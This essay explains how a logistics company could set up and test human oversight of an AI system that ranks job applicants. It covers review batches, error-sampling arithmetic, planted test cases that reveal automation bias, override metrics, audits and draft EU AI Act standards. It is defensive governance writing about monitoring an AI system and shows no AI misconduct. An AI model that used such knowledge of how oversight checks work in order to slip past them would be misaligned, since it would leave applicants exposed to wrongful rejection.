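Naming a specific harm makes clear what the recruiter should look for, which the word "responsibly" does not. It also makes clear what she cannot prevent, such as a slight bias against women that shows only across thousands of applications. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on a 2025 research seminar where a working group on hiring separated such aggregate risks from risks to individual applicants. In this company, an analyst compares scores across groups and the recruiter looks at individual applicants.

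If the standard is only that the ranking should be "accurate and fair", the recruiter has to invent her own, as the statistics tutors did. The standard could instead be whether two recruiters would both interview the applicant, which excludes cases on which reasonable people differ. But two recruiters can share a prejudice, so the criteria should also specify whether a career break matters.

The software picks the cases because a recruiter who picks her own will tend to pick interesting ones. The batch of 60 includes 12 shortlisted applications, the same proportion as among all applicants, because a batch made up only of rejections would reveal the AI's verdict before she read them. This lets her reach her first verdict independently. She then opens the extracted text, which may show that the AI lost half of a two-column CV.

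She may add people to the shortlist but not remove them, because a wrong addition leads to an unnecessary interview, while a wrong removal would cause the harm she is there to prevent. Holding rejections is the closest this system has to a stop button. The seminar's hiring group found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that do not run in real time. A hold is not entirely safe either, so it is limited to five days because good applicants may take other jobs while they wait.

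If nobody sets a review time, whoever is in the most hurry will decide how much time is "sufficient". Reviewing 60 applications at five minutes each takes five hours. The one-hour limit on sessions is a guess that can be corrected using the test results.

A course on bias can explain the problem without showing the recruiter which errors she herself misses. The 50 practice cases do show her, but many of them contain errors, so somebody should tell her afterwards how rare errors really are. Her weekly first verdicts give her practice with single applications, but a shortlist requires comparing all the applicants, so she also draws one up once a month.

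The three recruiters judge alone first to keep their opinions independent. The feedback includes test cases the recruiter missed, because she would otherwise hear only about applicants she added. If one of them is hired and does well, that is encouraging, but nobody finds out how the people the recruiter left rejected would have done.

The last two entries deal with cases where the recruiter is right but acting on her concern is inconvenient. A manager can ignore a "serious problem" indefinitely, but here the head of recruitment must respond within two days and give a written reason. The protection covers mistaken holds so that the recruiter does not wait until she is certain before placing one.

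### How many applications are enough?

The 36 random rejections a week come from a calculation. If a share p of rejections are errors, the chance that n random ones include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1%, the company needs 299 random applications for a 95% chance of including at least one error, since 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05. If the recruiter spots 70% of the errors she reads, each application has a 0.7% chance of leading to a catch, so she needs 427 applications for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

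| Error rate | Applications needed to include an error | Applications needed to catch one | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 36 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 357 hours |

She reads 36 random rejections a week, or 468 in a 13-week quarter, so she would probably notice a 1% error rate in that time. To notice a 0.1% rate as quickly, she would have to give up most of her other work.

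The calculation also helps interpret a quarter in which she finds no errors. If she does spot 70% of errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.9%. But up to 47 of the 5,200 rejections that quarter could still be wrong.

Random sampling is a poor way to find errors that affect a small group. Suppose 5% of rejected applicants have foreign qualifications, and the AI was wrong to reject one in ten of them. If the overall error rate is 1%, those mistakes make up half of all errors. The quarter's random sample would include only about 23 of these applicants, and the recruiter would have nearly a one-in-five chance of catching none of the errors among them. If she caught one or two, they would look like isolated mistakes. The analyst, who can compare all 260 such applicants, is more likely to see the pattern.

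The eight targeted cases cover known risks such as these. Suppose 40 of the 400 weekly rejections carry a known risk and 8% of those are errors, while the other 360 average less than one error a week. Over a quarter, the recruiter would catch about six errors in 104 targeted applications but only about three in 468 randomly selected ones.

The targeted sample does not represent the system as a whole, however. Someone who applied its 8% error rate to all rejections would expect 32 errors a week instead of four. The number of errors found can also rise because the company has improved its list of risks, and the list contains only risks someone has already thought of. The company should therefore report the two samples separately and use the random one to estimate the overall error rate.

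Even with both samples, she catches about nine of the 52 errors in a quarter, so most of the benefit has to come from finding their causes and having somebody fix them.

### Testing the recruiter and the role

The 70% in these calculations is an assumption, and the four weekly test cases measure the actual figure using seeded errors. Two recruiters choose old applications from people they would both interview, remove the names and attach a false low score. They also need to make up plausible reasons for the score, or the recruiter being tested will recognise the fakes. She knows that her batches contain test cases but not which ones.

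After a quarter she has seen 52 of these applicants. Suppose she wanted to interview 42 of them before she saw the score, but only 36 afterwards. Her final hit rate is 69%. She misjudged ten applications by herself and gave up six correct verdicts when the AI disagreed. More practice might help with the ten, but the six are a sign of automation bias, so how or when she sees the score should change.

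With only 52 planted errors, finding 36 is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 56% and 80%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that the two recruiters thought to plant.

A second reader provides an independent check on real cases. This reader judges everyone the recruiter added, mixed with an equal number of people she left rejected, without seeing her verdicts or the AI's. The results show how many of the additions were justified but very little about misses, because the recruiter would overlook only one or two real errors among the 468 random applications, and a second reader who went through 100 of them would probably find none. The company therefore needs the seeded errors even if it can afford a second reader.

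Override rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they are easily misread. Two recruiters who each add 20 applicants in a quarter have the same override rate, even if the second reader agrees with 15 of one recruiter's additions and three of the other's. A falling rate can mean that the AI has improved or that the recruiter has stopped reading. If a manager sets a minimum rate, recruiters will override the AI more often, but their overrides will probably be worse.

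Time per case can also mislead, but it is more useful when combined with the test cases. If the recruiter spends four minutes on the test cases she finds and 40 seconds on the ones she misses, she is probably hurrying. If she spends four minutes on both, she may not know what to look for.

The company should also check whether her interventions change what the system does later. Suppose she reports that the AI loses half of two-column CVs, and the vendor says it has solved the problem. The company can then rerun the affected CVs to see whether the repair worked, and a fixed set of 200 others to see whether it damaged anything else.

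Work-design questionnaires can show early that the job is getting worse. In the learning-assistant study, Faas and colleagues asked tutors the same questions about tutoring as about oversight. The company could likewise ask the recruiter about both her ordinary recruiting and her oversight. If her ratings of both fall in December, the cause is more likely to be the season than the oversight. The company should add a question about whether her reports change anything. A single overseer cannot answer anonymously, so her answers should go to someone who does not manage her.

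The evaluation group at the seminar also proposed comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. The company would do this by counting how many wrongful rejections remain after the recruiter has done her work, and how many suitable people she helped get an interview.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor from outside the company has a harder job, because she has to decide whether the oversight complies with the law. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe tests that range from checklists to experiments. The checklists include items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. In the experiments, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs.

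A company that adopted every weak wording in the specification could probably tick most boxes on such a checklist. Adding items helps only up to a point, because there could always be more. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention limits on how long an oversight task can last as one of many possible additions.

Experiments measure the right thing but need money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. A reliable conclusion often takes several studies. It may not carry over from hiring to autonomous vehicles, because an overseer in hiring may need training in ethical reasoning, while an overseer of autonomous vehicles may need to stay vigilant for hours. It is also unclear when to test again, for example after a software update or a change of staff. The published version, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* (2026), lists this timing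 among the main complications.

Some requirements are hard to test by either method. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so it is unclear whether a monitoring tool that detects one kind of unfairness counts as a success. Awareness of automation bias is hard to test because the recruiter could define the term perfectly and still give up six correct verdicts because of a low score. Comparing her verdicts before and after she sees the score avoids this problem by measuring her behavior rather than her knowledge.

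Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist result is not clear enough. That would save money but miss the worst cases, because an employer can produce a very clear checklist result by handing an overseer two sheets of paper and filing her signature. Auditors could instead test a few employers at random, including some with perfect paperwork.

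The objection that testing takes too much time is weaker when the employer collects the data itself. In the example, two recruiters who each spend five minutes per case on 52 test cases need just under nine hours a quarter. If the recruiter adds 20 people, the second reader needs a little over three hours. In total, testing takes 12 hours for 65 hours of oversight.

Comparing two designs takes much more data. The company would need about 93 test cases for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen had raised the hit rate from 50% to 70%. At four cases a week, testing both screens would take almost a year. A small firm with 20 applications a week could read them all in under two hours a week, but at a 1% error rate it would see only about ten errors a year. The vendor is better placed to compare screens because it can combine results from many customers, although their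 recruiters will have different workloads.

Langer, Lazar and Baum also worry that, without testable standards, small businesses may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, and that others may defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one.

### The standards so far

Official standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, develops most of the AI Act's standards.

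The first standard to appear does not cover human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission has since listed it in the EU's Official Journal, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

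The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gives 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. DIN's contents list has sections on how quickly a person must react, "overload and conflict", and reviewing who oversees what. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The recruiter's weekly batch would come closest to retrospective review, although she can still stop a rejection before it goes out.

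The draft also has separate sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. This is promising because an on-screen warning might satisfy an awareness requirement but could hardly count as a test.

A provider could follow the standard and still leave much of the recruiter's job undefined. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft includes a section on measures that the deployer implements, but the recruiter's employer decides her pay, her targets and her protection from an annoyed manager. A standard written for every sector also can't specify whether a career break should matter for a job in logistics.

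Critics of the draft may also have to wait for changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the public enquiry has a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a weakness pointed out in September 2026 could remain in the first edition. In November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

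DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Its title includes the phrase "guidance for human oversight of AI systems", so it may be more useful to employers who want advice than to auditors who need pass-or-fail criteria.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because standards were late, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on when standards appear. The logistics company therefore has to be ready by 2 December 2027, even if the standards are not.

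### When to redesign the role, add checks or withdraw the system

The company should decide what would count as failure before it sees any results, since almost any hit rate can seem acceptable in hindsight. It might set the warning level at 30 or fewer hits in the 52 test cases. A recruiter whose true hit rate is still 70% would score that low in only about one out of every 25 quarters. One such quarter would justify looking into the causes, and two in a row would justify changing the job.

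The role needs redesigning if the recruiter is able to find the errors but the way the job is set up makes it hard for her to do so. Suppose that over two quarters she finds 80% of test cases in the first half of her sessions and 50% in the second half. The obvious change to try is shorter sessions. If she repeatedly changes correct verdicts after seeing the score, the software could ask her to write a reason before each change. If she spends less and less time on each application, the company should check whether her other work has increased before it questions her diligence.

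Some results would show that improving the recruiter's job is not enough. If the second reader confirms most of her additions but the same errors keep coming back, the problem lies with whoever receives her reports. The company could send the reports to someone who has no hiring targets, and show the board every refusal to act. If the analyst finds that equally suitable women get lower scores, the company needs a regular outside check on the whole system. If the two recruiters who choose the test cases disagree about one in three applications, the company has no usable standard for what counts as an error. The head of recruitment would have to rewrite the criteria before anyone could test the recruiter fairly.

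The company should withdraw the system if serious errors continue after these changes, or if preventing them would mean reading every rejected application. Reading all 400 would take 33 hours a week, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. The company should also withdraw the system if it won't pay for the five hours of oversight on which the decision to use it depended. The seminar's hiring group warned against relying too much on oversight, as a company would if it kept a discriminatory ranking because a recruiter was watching it.

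A harder case is a system that works well even though its overseer adds almost nothing. Suppose recruiters working without AI wrongly reject 3% of applicants, the AI wrongly rejects 1%, and the recruiter's reviews barely change that figure. Going back to unaided recruiters would harm more applicants. The company could reasonably keep the AI while it looks for oversight that works, which the AI Act will require from December 2027 anyway. But it would have to justify the system by its measured accuracy and stop telling applicants that a person makes sure the ranking is right.
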